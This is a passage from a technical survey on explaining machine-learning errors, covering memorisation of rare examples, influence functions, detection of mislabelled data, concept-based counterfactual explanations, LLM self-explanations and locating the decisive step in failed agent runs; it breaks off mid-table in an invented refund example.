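*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorising single examples can be necessary for high accuracy, although textbooks usually treat it as a flaw. The paper treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a "long tail". A network may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one.

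Suppose a training set has 50,000 images and includes exactly one of a certain kind. If that kind makes up about 1 in 50,000 of all images, memorising the example will help with others like it, but if it makes up 1 in 5 million and turned up by luck, memorising it is almost useless. Feldman calls the first subpopulation atypical and the second an outlier, and his central point is that it is impossible to tell from a single example which of the two it came from. A network that ignored all one-off examples would therefore lose the useful ones too. In his numerical example, with 50,000 possible items and frequencies that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the training examples occur only once. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%.

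Later experiments mostly support him. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorisation in a network trained on a version of ImageNet with some deliberately small classes. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and results for larger classes were mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) makes the same argument about oddly written 3s in MNIST, which a network handles worse when privacy-preserving training limits what it can learn from any one example. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cites supporting evidence from images and text, but it also warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical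 datasets.

### Influence without retraining

Few engineers can train thousands of networks to explain one mistake. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted for neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect from a single trained network. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, give the formula for the effect of training example $j$ on test example $k$:

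$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L_k^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_j$$

$L_k$ is the loss on the test example, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and $\epsilon_j$ is a small extra weight on the training example. The gradients $\nabla L_j$ and $\nabla L_k$ list how the loss on each example would respond to a slight change in each of the network's weights. $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions after the adjustment for curvature, the result is negative, which means that the training example lowers the test loss. A positive result means that it raises the test loss.

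Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a 4 that their network classified as a 2. Of the ten most influential training images, six were 2s that looked like the misread 4 and had positive scores, and three were 4s with negative scores. Researchers call training images with positive scores "harmful", but these six were correctly labelled. The network's mistake is understandable, and deleting good 2s would be a poor way to correct it.

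The signs of the scores can also confuse readers because papers define them differently. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score for a training example that supports the prediction the model made. This roughly agrees with the other convention when the prediction is wrong, since an example that supports an error is harmful, but the signs are opposite when the prediction is correct.

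Exact curvature is infeasible to compute for most networks. ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11 million weights, so $H$ would have about 120 trillion entries. Jørgensen and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $H$ for digits, and for chest X-rays they use only the network's last layer. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, the number of memorised images they could detect fell from 18,099 to 38, and most of the high-influence pairs no longer looked alike. Their shortcut wasn't identical to the one used for X-rays, but the result suggests that much of a training example's effect lies in the latent features, which a last-layer calculation holds fixed.

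Even exact calculations can disagree, because "influence" covers several different counterfactuals. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that one must choose which behaviour to measure, what to do to the training example, and how the model then responds. In a simple classifier for which they could compute the answers accurately, removing an example produced different rankings from giving it more weight, and measuring the loss produced different rankings from measuring the score of one class.

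Measuring influence on the loss or on the correct class's score can give quite different results. Li and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels, then used 5,000 separate images with trusted labels to look for harmful training examples. One method, TracIn, adds up influence over the course of training. Of the tenth of training images it ranked most harmful, 54% were mislabelled when it measured the effect on the trusted images' loss, compared with 83% when it used the correct class's score. Removing that tenth and retraining raised accuracy by 1.1 points using the loss and 3.2 using the score. Another method, LiSSA, did worse overall with the score than with the loss. Ranking by similarity alone did little better than chance, so the training image that most resembles a mistake is not necessarily the one that caused it.

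### Rare or mislabelled?

Feldman and Zhang found that the images with high memorisation scores were a mixture of atypical, outlying and mislabelled examples. *f-INE* (2025) explains why mislabelled examples score highly. Each one has a strong influence on itself because nothing else in the data pushes the network towards its incorrect label. The only example of a rare kind has a strong influence on itself for the same reason.

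Two images in a hypothetical training set are both labelled 8. One is the only 8 in the set with an open upper loop. The other is a 3 that somebody labelled 8 by mistake.

| | Rare but valid 8 | 3 mislabelled as 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that return 8 when trained with it | 95% | 95% |
| Networks that return 8 when trained without it | 2% | 2% |
| Memorisation score | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Effect on similar test images | Corrects open-loop 8s | Turns some 3s into 8s |
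| Repair | Keep it and collect more like it | Relabel or remove it |

An engineer who relies on the memorisation score would treat both images alike, and for one of them that would make the network worse. If she removes both, the network will misread the next open-loop 8, but if she keeps both and collects more images like them with the same labels, it will learn to read some 3s as 8s. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, states more generally that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

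A training image's effect on similar test images separates the two, provided such images exist and are labelled correctly. This is why Li and colleagues needed their trusted set. A training image that resembles nothing in the trusted set has almost no measurable influence on that set, so someone has to look at the image.

The problem is easier when the mislabelled image is ordinary. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled a random 20% of the 9s in a training set of 4s and 9s. With a suitable threshold, the average influence on misclassified test images flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. That is roughly 1,070 correct alarms and 42 false ones, in a set of 11,791 images with about 1,190 false labels. But most of the relabelled 9s must have looked like thousands of correctly labelled 9s, so the right label could be inferred from the rest of the data. Feldman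 argues that in real datasets people mostly mislabel atypical examples, and the rest of the data is much less help with those.

Some methods for detecting mislabelled examples track each example through training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two pictures of harmless moles, one labelled correctly and one labelled as melanoma, a skin cancer. The correctly labelled mole was hard to learn, and the network's uncertainty alone could not reliably distinguish the two. Recording whether the predictions agreed with the label during training helped. For mislabelled images, the predictions mostly disagreed with the label throughout, while for hard but correctly labelled images they sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. Predictions for an image that is the only one of its kind could presumably also disagree with its label until the network memorises it,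 so this signal probably works best for images that are difficult but not unique.

Detectors can also be biased against rare cases. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors using a model's raw confidence tended to rate examples from small classes as less trustworthy. This tendency disappeared after calibration, which adjusts the confidence to match how often the model is right.

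Collecting more data is another test. *APEX* (2026) cites work that links atypical but valid examples to uncertainty that more data can reduce, and noisy examples to uncertainty that it can't. Suppose an engineer adds twenty carefully labelled open-loop 8s to the training data. If the network then classifies the original as an 8 without having trained on it, the original was rare and its label was right. If the network returns 3 with more confidence than before, the label was probably wrong.

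### Does removing suspects help?

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed examples with suspected wrong labels and retrained in 22 settings with noisy data. Accuracy rose every time, by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by no more than 1.8 points either way. The gains were largest where the noise was heaviest, at 28 to 47 points when 60% of the labels were random errors. In most datasets, at least 90% of the removed labels were wrong.

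*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found the opposite for a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its Play store. No method of dropping suspected mislabeled apps from the training data improved the model. Before any were dropped, the model had a 0.79 chance of ranking a removed app above one that stayed. Dropping the small group that several detection methods agreed on lowered that chance by only 0.0003, but dropping a larger group, the apps with inconsistent predictions, lowered it by 0.023. The paper's explanation is that the flagged apps also carried useful information, much as Feldman's theory would predict. The test set also contained the same kinds of wrong labels as the training set, so some correct predictions would have been counted as errors.

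Together, the two results suggest removing flagged examples only when most of their labels are known to be wrong. A person can estimate that share by checking a random sample of the flags, which takes much less work than finding out after retraining.

### When the test label is wrong

The label of the misclassified case can be wrong too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with new ones that people had assigned from scratch. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50, a common classifier, appears to get wrong, 28% are mislabelled. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, excluding a few that the annotators couldn't decide on.

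An image that all 66 classifiers get wrong does not necessarily show anything unusual. Only 11% of these images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. The shares depend on who relabelled the images. A second set of human labels raises the share with wrong original labels from 61% to 69%, and the two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

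An explanation of an error uses the dataset's label as its target class, so the explanation is misleading if that label is wrong. PIECE would compare the image with a class it doesn't belong to and therefore find many exceptional features. A counterfactual search would turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one and present the difference as the reason for a mistake. On a dataset like ImageNet, where more than a quarter of one classifier's apparent errors have wrong labels, it makes sense to check the label before explaining an error.

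## Can a counterfactual name the cause in human concepts?

PIECE changes latent features that have no names, so a viewer has to compare two pictures and work out what the difference means. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the change in words instead. In their main example, a network classifies a photograph of a zebra as an African hunting dog, a wild dog with a blotchy coat. Their method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), returns a list of concepts with scores. Adding *stripes* or removing *polka dots* would make the correct answer more likely. This partly meets Browne and Swift's demand that the changed quantities mean something to people.

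### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in a network's latent features that corresponds to a human concept. To find the one for stripes, an engineer collects 100 images with stripes and 100 without, and runs them all through the network to get their latent features. She then fits a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the flat surface that best separates the two groups. The concept vector $c_i$ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that surface. For a new image with latent features $z$, the margin

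$$m_i = c_i \cdot z + \phi_i$$

is the distance from the surface, where $\phi_i$ is a constant. It is positive on the striped side and negative on the other.

Abid and colleagues did this for 170 concepts, including objects (mirror), settings (street), textures (metal) and image qualities (blurriness). They kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new images, a lenient threshold since guessing gets 50%. The example images need not come from the network's own training data, so an engineer can use the method on a network she has downloaded.

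A good concept classifier shows that the latent features contain information about stripes, but not that the network uses it to recognise zebras. A list of concepts also leaves out how they relate to each other. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) mention in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that listing "fluffy" and "ear" doesn't establish that the ear is fluffy. Similarly, "stripes" could describe the zebra or the fence behind it.

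### Adding stripes to the zebra

CCE looks for a mix of concepts that corrects the prediction when added to the latent features. If $s_i$ is the score of concept $i$, meaning how much of it to add, the search is

$$\min_{s}\; L\Big(y,\; t\big(z + \sum_i s_i\, d_i\, c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert s\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert s\rVert_2 \qquad \text{with } s_i^{\min} \le s_i \le s_i^{\max}$$

Here $t$ is the part of the network that turns latent features into class probabilities, $y$ is the correct label (zebra), and $L$ is the network's loss on that label. $d_i$ is the largest margin among the images used to learn the concept, so a score of 1 for stripes adds as much of the concept as the most striped image had. The formula selects the mix of concepts that best turns the prediction into zebra, with penalties for using many concepts ($\alpha$) and for using large amounts of them ($\beta$).

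Abid and colleagues call the limits on each score validity constraints. CCE can't add a concept that the margin shows is already present, or remove one that it shows is absent. CCE also can't add more of a concept than the training examples had. Suppose the most striped example has a margin of 4 and the zebra photograph has a margin of −1. CCE can then add at most (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25.

The published formula for the lower limit seems to be wrong. Suppose the photograph has a margin of 1 for polka dots and the examples range from −3 to 4. Removing dots until the margin reaches −3 requires a score of (−3 − 1) / 4 = −1. The formula divides by −3 instead, which gives +1.33 and would force CCE to add dots to an image that already has them.

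Abid and colleagues show why the constraints are needed, using a network whose training images showed dogs only near water or on beds. A simpler version of CCE without the constraints attributed the misclassification of a dog near water partly to a lack of water. With the constraints, the score for water fell. But the constraints can also rule out the right explanation. If a zebra is misclassified because its stripes are faint, CCE can cite the stripes only if the concept classifier fails to detect them.

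The constraints also do much of the work of fitting the explanation to the image. In the animal experiments, only one layer of weights came after the latent features. Adding concept $i$ therefore changes zebra's lead over hunting dog by

$$s_i\, d_i\, (w_{\text{zebra}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot c_i$$

in the notation used earlier for class scores. Nothing in this expression except $s_i$ depends on the photograph. The pear classifier had the same property, since its smallest edit pointed in the same direction for a round pear and a pale one. Without the constraints, all zebras misclassified as hunting dogs would get much the same ranking of concepts, apart from the smaller influence of the other classes.

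### Twenty planted correlations

To test whether CCE finds the right concept, Abid and colleagues made networks with known faults. They built 20 training sets, each with 750 images in five animal classes. In each set, they planted a spurious correlation by giving all the images of one class the same object or setting. For example, every dog was in snow. They retrained the last layer of an existing network on each set. For each network, they then ran CCE on 50 misclassified images that lacked the planted concept.

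| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank of planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a control network | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

The ranks are averages over the 20 networks. The most convincing part of the result is the low score of the control network, which had learned from animals in randomly chosen settings. The images and the concept list were the same, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned. In the pear example, exposing a faulty constant required this kind of comparison between classifiers.

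The control network's separate results, however, average about 7% rather than the 4% in the summary, mostly because CCE listed water for 66% of the bird images and horses for 50% of one set of dog images. The network may have learned a natural link between birds and water, or these may be false alarms, and an engineer with only that network to examine could not tell which.

CoCoX (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) explains a prediction with "fault-lines", which are minimal sets of concepts to add or remove so that the prediction changes. In an example from *CX-ToM* (2021), changing the prediction from goat to sheep requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns. The 73% is weak evidence against CoCoX because Abid and colleagues had to write their own version, as the published code did not contain the algorithm and the paper did not give its settings. Their version also chose from all the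 concepts, whereas the original considers only those selected for the two classes involved.

Searching for a mix of concepts scored four points higher on average than trying one concept at a time, mostly because of a single network trained on dogs with chairs. On that network, the mixed search scored 98% and the single-concept search scored 36%. Without it, both methods would score about 94%.

Abid and colleagues also planted weaker correlations, which are closer to what an engineer would see in practice. CCE still found the concept in most cases when only about 20% of the training images in the class contained it.

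### The network's habit or the cause of this error?

The paper's abstract describes the planted correlation as the cause of the mistakes. According to figures in the appendix, the 20 networks misclassified an average of 18% of images when the planted concept was present and 50% when it was absent. If the two groups of images were otherwise equally difficult, about 18 of every 50 errors in the second group, more than a third, would probably have happened even with the concept present. Yet CCE listed the planted concept for 95% of the errors.

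The mismatch is clearest for the network trained on elephants near buildings. Its accuracy was 82% with buildings and 72% without, so most of its errors on elephants without buildings probably had another cause, but CCE listed buildings for every one. These accuracies are rough because each group had only 50 images, but the general point doesn't depend on one network: CCE reliably found the association each network had learned, but didn't distinguish errors caused by that association from other errors. Errors from one network also tend to get similar explanations, so the test is better evidence about 20 networks than about 1,000 separate mistakes.

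### Dark skin and side-view X-rays

Abid and colleagues then applied CCE to medical errors, where nobody knew the cause in advance. One network sorted photographs of skin into 114 conditions and was right 20% of the time. For this test they added eight concepts, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur. The training data for allergic contact dermatitis, a skin reaction, had 259 images of the lightest skin, 137 of intermediate skin and 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them dark skin was among the three concepts that CCE most wanted removed. (At least one of the figures may refer to a different set of images, since a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing would put only about six such images in the test set.)

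The other network looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images, from the US National Institutes of Health, were all frontal views, while the test images from Stanford included lateral views, taken from the side. Abid and colleagues chose 150 lateral images that the network had misclassified. In all 150, "lateral view" received the most negative score.

Both explanations are good leads. They point to kinds of images that were rare or missing in training, so these counterfactuals also identify exceptions. But the two samples contain only images that had the concept in question and that the model got wrong, so they can't show whether the concept made errors more likely.

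The perfect score on the X-rays is also less surprising than it looks. If the concept vectors were again learned just before the last layer, removing "lateral view" would push the pneumothorax score in the same direction for every image. That could correct missed cases or false alarms, but not both, so all 150 errors would have to be of one type. Abid and colleagues don't report which type, though this would matter to a doctor.

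### The missing comparison

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives a definition that shows what is missing. An attribute counts as an error attribute for class $y$ only if

$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}})$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $S_{y,\,\text{attr}}$ is the set of cases in the class that have the attribute, and $S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}}$ is the set of those that don't. For the skin network, this means comparing errors on dark and light skin among patients who all have allergic contact dermatitis. The network was wrong about 80% of skin images overall. If it misclassified 24 of 30 such images on dark skin and 80 of 100 on light skin, the error rates would both be 80%, and dark skin would not be an error attribute even though CCE flagged it 23 times out of 24. If it misclassified only 40 of the 100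 on light skin, the explanation would be much stronger.

Running CCE on correctly classified images of dark skin would also help. If removing dark skin raises the network's confidence in those too, the concept describes a general tendency of the network and doesn't explain why it failed on these 24 images and not the others.

The appendix gives neither comparison. For the X-rays, it reports that the network had a 0.903 chance of ranking a patient with pneumothorax above one without it on images from its training source, and a 0.779 chance on images from Stanford. That drop includes the effect of every difference between the two sets of images, not just the angle. A dermatologist confirmed that the skin explanations were plausible, but an expert can judge this without knowing how often the network is right about similar patients.

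Even a large difference in error rates might have another source; photographs of dark skin could come from clinics with worse cameras, for example. The most direct test is to change only one property. Abid and colleagues took 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples and gradually turned them grey until a network misclassified them. The score for adding greenness generally rose as the colour faded, though a few images didn't follow the trend. We know that the loss of colour caused the errors because nothing else changed.

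The same approach would work for some of the medical explanations. CCE attributed one skin error to blur, so an engineer could blur correctly classified photographs of the same condition and see whether the network starts to fail. Many patients have both a frontal and a lateral X-ray taken during one visit, so she could also compare the network's predictions for two views of the same chest.

### When the right concept isn't on the list

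CCE can explain a mistake only with concepts that someone has put on its list. To see what happens when the right concept is missing, Abid and colleagues repeated the planted-correlation test with the planted concept removed from the list. They report the five highest-ranked concepts for each network, averaged over 50 mistakes. Here are four of the 20 results.

| Class and planted concept | Top five without it |
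|---|---|
| Dogs on beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cats with keyboards | Cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
| Dogs in snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephants near buildings | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

Abid and colleagues conclude that the lists hint at the missing concept in almost every case. That seems right for beds and keyboards, but the hint is much easier to see when you already know the answer. Someone who read "mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight" might well start collecting pictures of dogs near vehicles. Nobody tested whether people could guess the planted concept from these lists, and Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work.

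The bigger problem is that CCE's output doesn't show when its concept list is incomplete. CCE ranks only the concepts it has, and similar concepts have similar vectors, so a related concept can score highly in place of a missing one. For the skin images, CCE sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues suspect that those vectors resemble some relevant skin texture, and they say users can easily discard such concepts. But a wrong concept that sounds medically reasonable would be harder to spot.

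Other methods look for concepts in the network itself, for example by grouping similar latent features. Lee and colleagues explain that this avoids relying on an incomplete list of concepts, but the groups may not mean anything to people, and someone still has to name them.

### Concepts from language models

Recent methods use language models to suggest concepts, so the engineer doesn't have to think of them all. Most of these methods explain error slices (groups of similar cases on which a model does badly) rather than single mistakes. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model reads a selection of sentences and proposes attributes that a classifier may depend on. The program then finds images that seem to lack each attribute, and keeps the hypothesis if their error rate is well above the average for their class. *GH-ESD* (2025) also tests proposed hypotheses statistically, but it explains errors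 in programs that locate objects in images, where errors can depend on what is next to an object.

*HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes, including properties of the background, and possible values for each, then searches their combinations for error slices. It found about 500 such slices in the image classifications of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. As with PIECE's exceptional features, a search this wide will flag some combinations by chance, so the results need strict checks.

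In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) get concept vectors from text. They put captions that mention a concept through CLIP's text encoder, average the results, and learn a linear map between CLIP's latent features and those of the network they want to explain. Adding a concept then takes a few sentences instead of 100 example images. They then look for minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction, meaning that erasing only part of a set would not be enough.

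For trucks that one network had misclassified, a search limited to sets of one or two concepts from a list of 300 found an average of 401 of these minimal sets per image. With a different way of erasing concepts, the same search found 43. CCE's penalties lead it to one short answer, so its users don't see how many others there may be. The definition requires only that the prediction change. Erasing a set might change the prediction for a lake from pasture to forest, so when explaining an error, one also has to check that the new prediction is correct.

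Each image has hundreds of valid explanations, too many for a person to read, so Canizales and colleagues look for explanations that many images share. In most of the groups they studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, and the most common explanations in one half of a group were mostly the same as in the other half. But with so many valid explanations per image, it isn't surprising that a few cover the whole group, and a shared explanation is not necessarily the right one.

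Some common explanations also look wrong. One explanation for lakes that CLIP had misclassified as forest consisted of the concepts smoke, rat and duck. Canizales and colleagues used a language model to judge which concepts were relevant, and they regard irrelevant ones as possible signs of spurious correlations. They also suspect that poor mapping to CLIP's latent features may explain why one type of network had more irrelevant concepts. An irrelevant concept such as "rat" could therefore result from a fault in the classifier or in the mapping.

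### Building the concepts into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model avoids the translation by predicting concepts first, then predicting the class only from those concepts. A bird classifier might first predict that a bird is medium-sized and beside a lake, then classify it as a waterbird. If someone corrects one of the concepts, the model recalculates the class.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to explain groups of errors. It measures how much setting each concept to present or absent would change the predictions for misclassified images, and keeps the concepts with the largest effects. It then groups the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that matter most to membership. The table shows how well CB-SLICE recovered known error groups in four datasets, measured as the share of each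 discovered group's ten most typical images that belonged to the matching known group. Domino is an earlier method that describes error groups with CLIP.

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64% | 40% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 41% | 50% | 100% |

These figures are for models that learned the concepts and classes together. CB-SLICE had an important advantage because its concept lists included the attributes that defined many of the known groups. In the digit test, for instance, the researchers coloured most pairs of 1s red and added "red" to the concepts. Like CCE's 95%, the result shows how well the method can do when the right concept is on the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may do worse with incomplete or inaccurate concepts.

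One of their examples includes the kind of comparison that CCE's medical cases lack. The Waterbirds dataset puts most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water, so a water background could lead a model to mistake a landbird for a waterbird. However, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In the group that CB-SLICE found, the model had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and no landbird was both medium-sized and beside a lake. The combination of background and predicted size is a better explanation than the background alone, although the error rate for landbirds on water whose size the model got right would make it stronger.

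CB-SLICE also found groups in which the model predicted all the key concepts correctly but still got the class wrong. In one such group, pairs of 1s that weren't red, the model recognised both digits but added them up wrongly because the training data contained few uncoloured pairs of 1s. This is an exception-based explanation, since each concept was common and only the combination was rare. An engineer would fix this error by collecting more examples of the combination, whereas for a misread concept she would work on how the model recognises it.

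*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to produce counterfactuals along with its predictions. In the paper's example, a model grades arthritis from a knee X-ray and predicts grade 2 because it detects bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Without the spurs it would still predict grade 2, which is a semi-factual, but with a normal joint space it would predict grade 1. If a doctor says that grade 1 is correct, the counterfactual suggests that the model misjudged the joint space, which the doctor can check on the X-ray. That explanation is easier to verify than a score for a direction in latent features.

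Both methods need a concept bottleneck model, so an engineer with an ordinary network has to train a new model or add a bottleneck to the old one. Dominici and colleagues found that training with counterfactuals made their model rely on fewer concepts, so its explanations may not apply to a model trained without counterfactuals. Lee and colleagues describe concept leakage, in which the numbers meant to represent concepts also carry other information that helps the model predict the class. If the number for "narrow joint space" also encodes which hospital took the X-ray, changing it could correct the prediction even though the model had judged the joint space correctly.

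## How are the errors of language models and agents explained?

With images, most of the difficulty was in turning pixels and latent features into something a person can understand. For a language model, a counterfactual can be the input text with a few words replaced, which people can read directly, but choosing the edit is still hard. Agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, add the problem of choosing which step to change.

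### Editing a few words

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) set out an early version of the method. An expert takes a test sentence and writes close variants of it, each with its own correct label. The sentence and its variants form a contrast set, and the model passes only if it labels every member correctly. This is a strict standard, since a model that labels 90% of single sentences correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴).

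Suppose a classifier labels the review "I expected to hate this film, and I was wrong" as negative. Three one-word edits might give these results.

| Edit | Correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Positive | Negative |
| "hate" becomes "dislike" | Positive | Negative |
| "wrong" becomes "right" | Negative | Negative |
| "hate" becomes "love" | Negative | Positive |

Changing "wrong" to "right" makes the prediction correct, but only because the classifier ignores that word. The counterfactual that changes "hate" to "love" reaches the target class but also makes the review negative, so the classifier is wrong again. Together, the four results suggest that the classifier relies on the verb, which no single edit would have shown. As with the sales forecasts, an edit can change the correct answer, so someone has to label every variant.

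Writing variants by hand is slow. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on human-written counterfactuals to produce new ones. It generates variants without using the classifier, and a filter then keeps those that change the prediction most. People who saw the variants could not predict the classifier's output for them, so the classifier has to be run on them.

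### Can a model state its own counterfactual?

Researchers can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on three prediction tasks: whether a house's price exceeds $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education; and whether a person has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to change the case so that it would get the opposite answer. They then gave the model the changed case in a new conversation to check whether its prediction changed.

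Each task has fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and map its decision boundary completely. This gave them the true minimal edit for every case. They used Gower's distance, which divides each change by the range of the feature and averages over the features. Bedrooms range from 1 to 5, so adding one is a quarter of the range and, with four features, a distance of 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. If $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the model's counterfactual and $z_M$ the nearest case with the opposite prediction, the excess distance is

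$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

The table gives the results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The excess distances cover only the counterfactuals that did change the prediction.

| Task | Excess distance, any counterfactual | Excess distance, smallest edit requested | Exact minimal edit, any counterfactual | Exact minimal edit, smallest requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
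| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 18% |

When o3 could choose any counterfactual, its prediction changed every time, but the edits were much larger than necessary. To make a house expensive, it chose the largest one in the dataset in 46% of cases. The model would have called a 10,000-square-foot house expensive, but this reveals almost nothing about where the model's boundary for "expensive" lies. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, o3's prediction changed only about 40% of the time. On the income task, the average rate of changed predictions across all seven models fell from 97% to 36%.

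Edits that are too small do more harm, because the explanations are false. A doctor might hear that the model would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 130, when it would still have predicted high risk.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why these edits fail. When they reworded one model's income task in 50 ways, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, which is evidence against an unstable decision boundary making the task impossible. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the best models either, since o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. The researchers suspect that the models don't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 written reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never checked whether an edit would change its own answer, and it often wrote as if another model were making the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised its success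 rate only from 21% to 23%. This evidence comes from one model on one task, and a reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The experiment has two other limits. Its inputs are all the possible combinations of values rather than records of real people, so they have no correct labels, and the results concern predictions in general rather than errors. The seven models also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although the more capable of the seven showed no clear advantage.

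*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines what makes such explanations more reliable. It measures whether the model's edit to the text flips the prediction, how close the edited text stays to the original, and how much the edit overlaps with the words that people marked as evidence. A faithful counterfactual will score badly on overlap if the model relies on words that no person would mark.

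An engineer can test a model's counterfactual explanations instead of trusting them. She can ask for a counterfactual without requiring the smallest edit, check it in a new conversation, and then undo the changes one at a time, as she would with an 8 redrawn by a generator.

### Finding the decisive step

An agent that books a flight or refunds a customer may take dozens of steps, such as searching for documents or sending an email. Its error is a failed task, and the log seldom shows where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. Step $t$ is decisive if

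$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition also assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right, although the agent might make another mistake.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Language models given the same task reached at most 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent, but only 14.2% in identifying the step.

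The labels are part of the problem. The experts judged what a correction would have done without running it, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 of the failures and found the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a bad diagnosis.

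Later systems score higher. *AgenTracer* (2025) reran failed runs with changed steps and planted errors in others, then used the results to train a small model that outperformed much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%. But *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows that some published scores are no better than that of a rule that always names the first step. On the larger part of Who&When, this rule gets 15.9%, while published accuracies range from 12.5% to 51.6%.

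### One run with two repairs

In this invented example, an agent handles a complaint about a late delivery. The shop owes the customer 15% of an €80 order, or €12, and its system allows only one refund per order. The last two columns show how often the agent completes the task in five reruns from that step, with the replacement action and with the original action.

| Step | What the agent did | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
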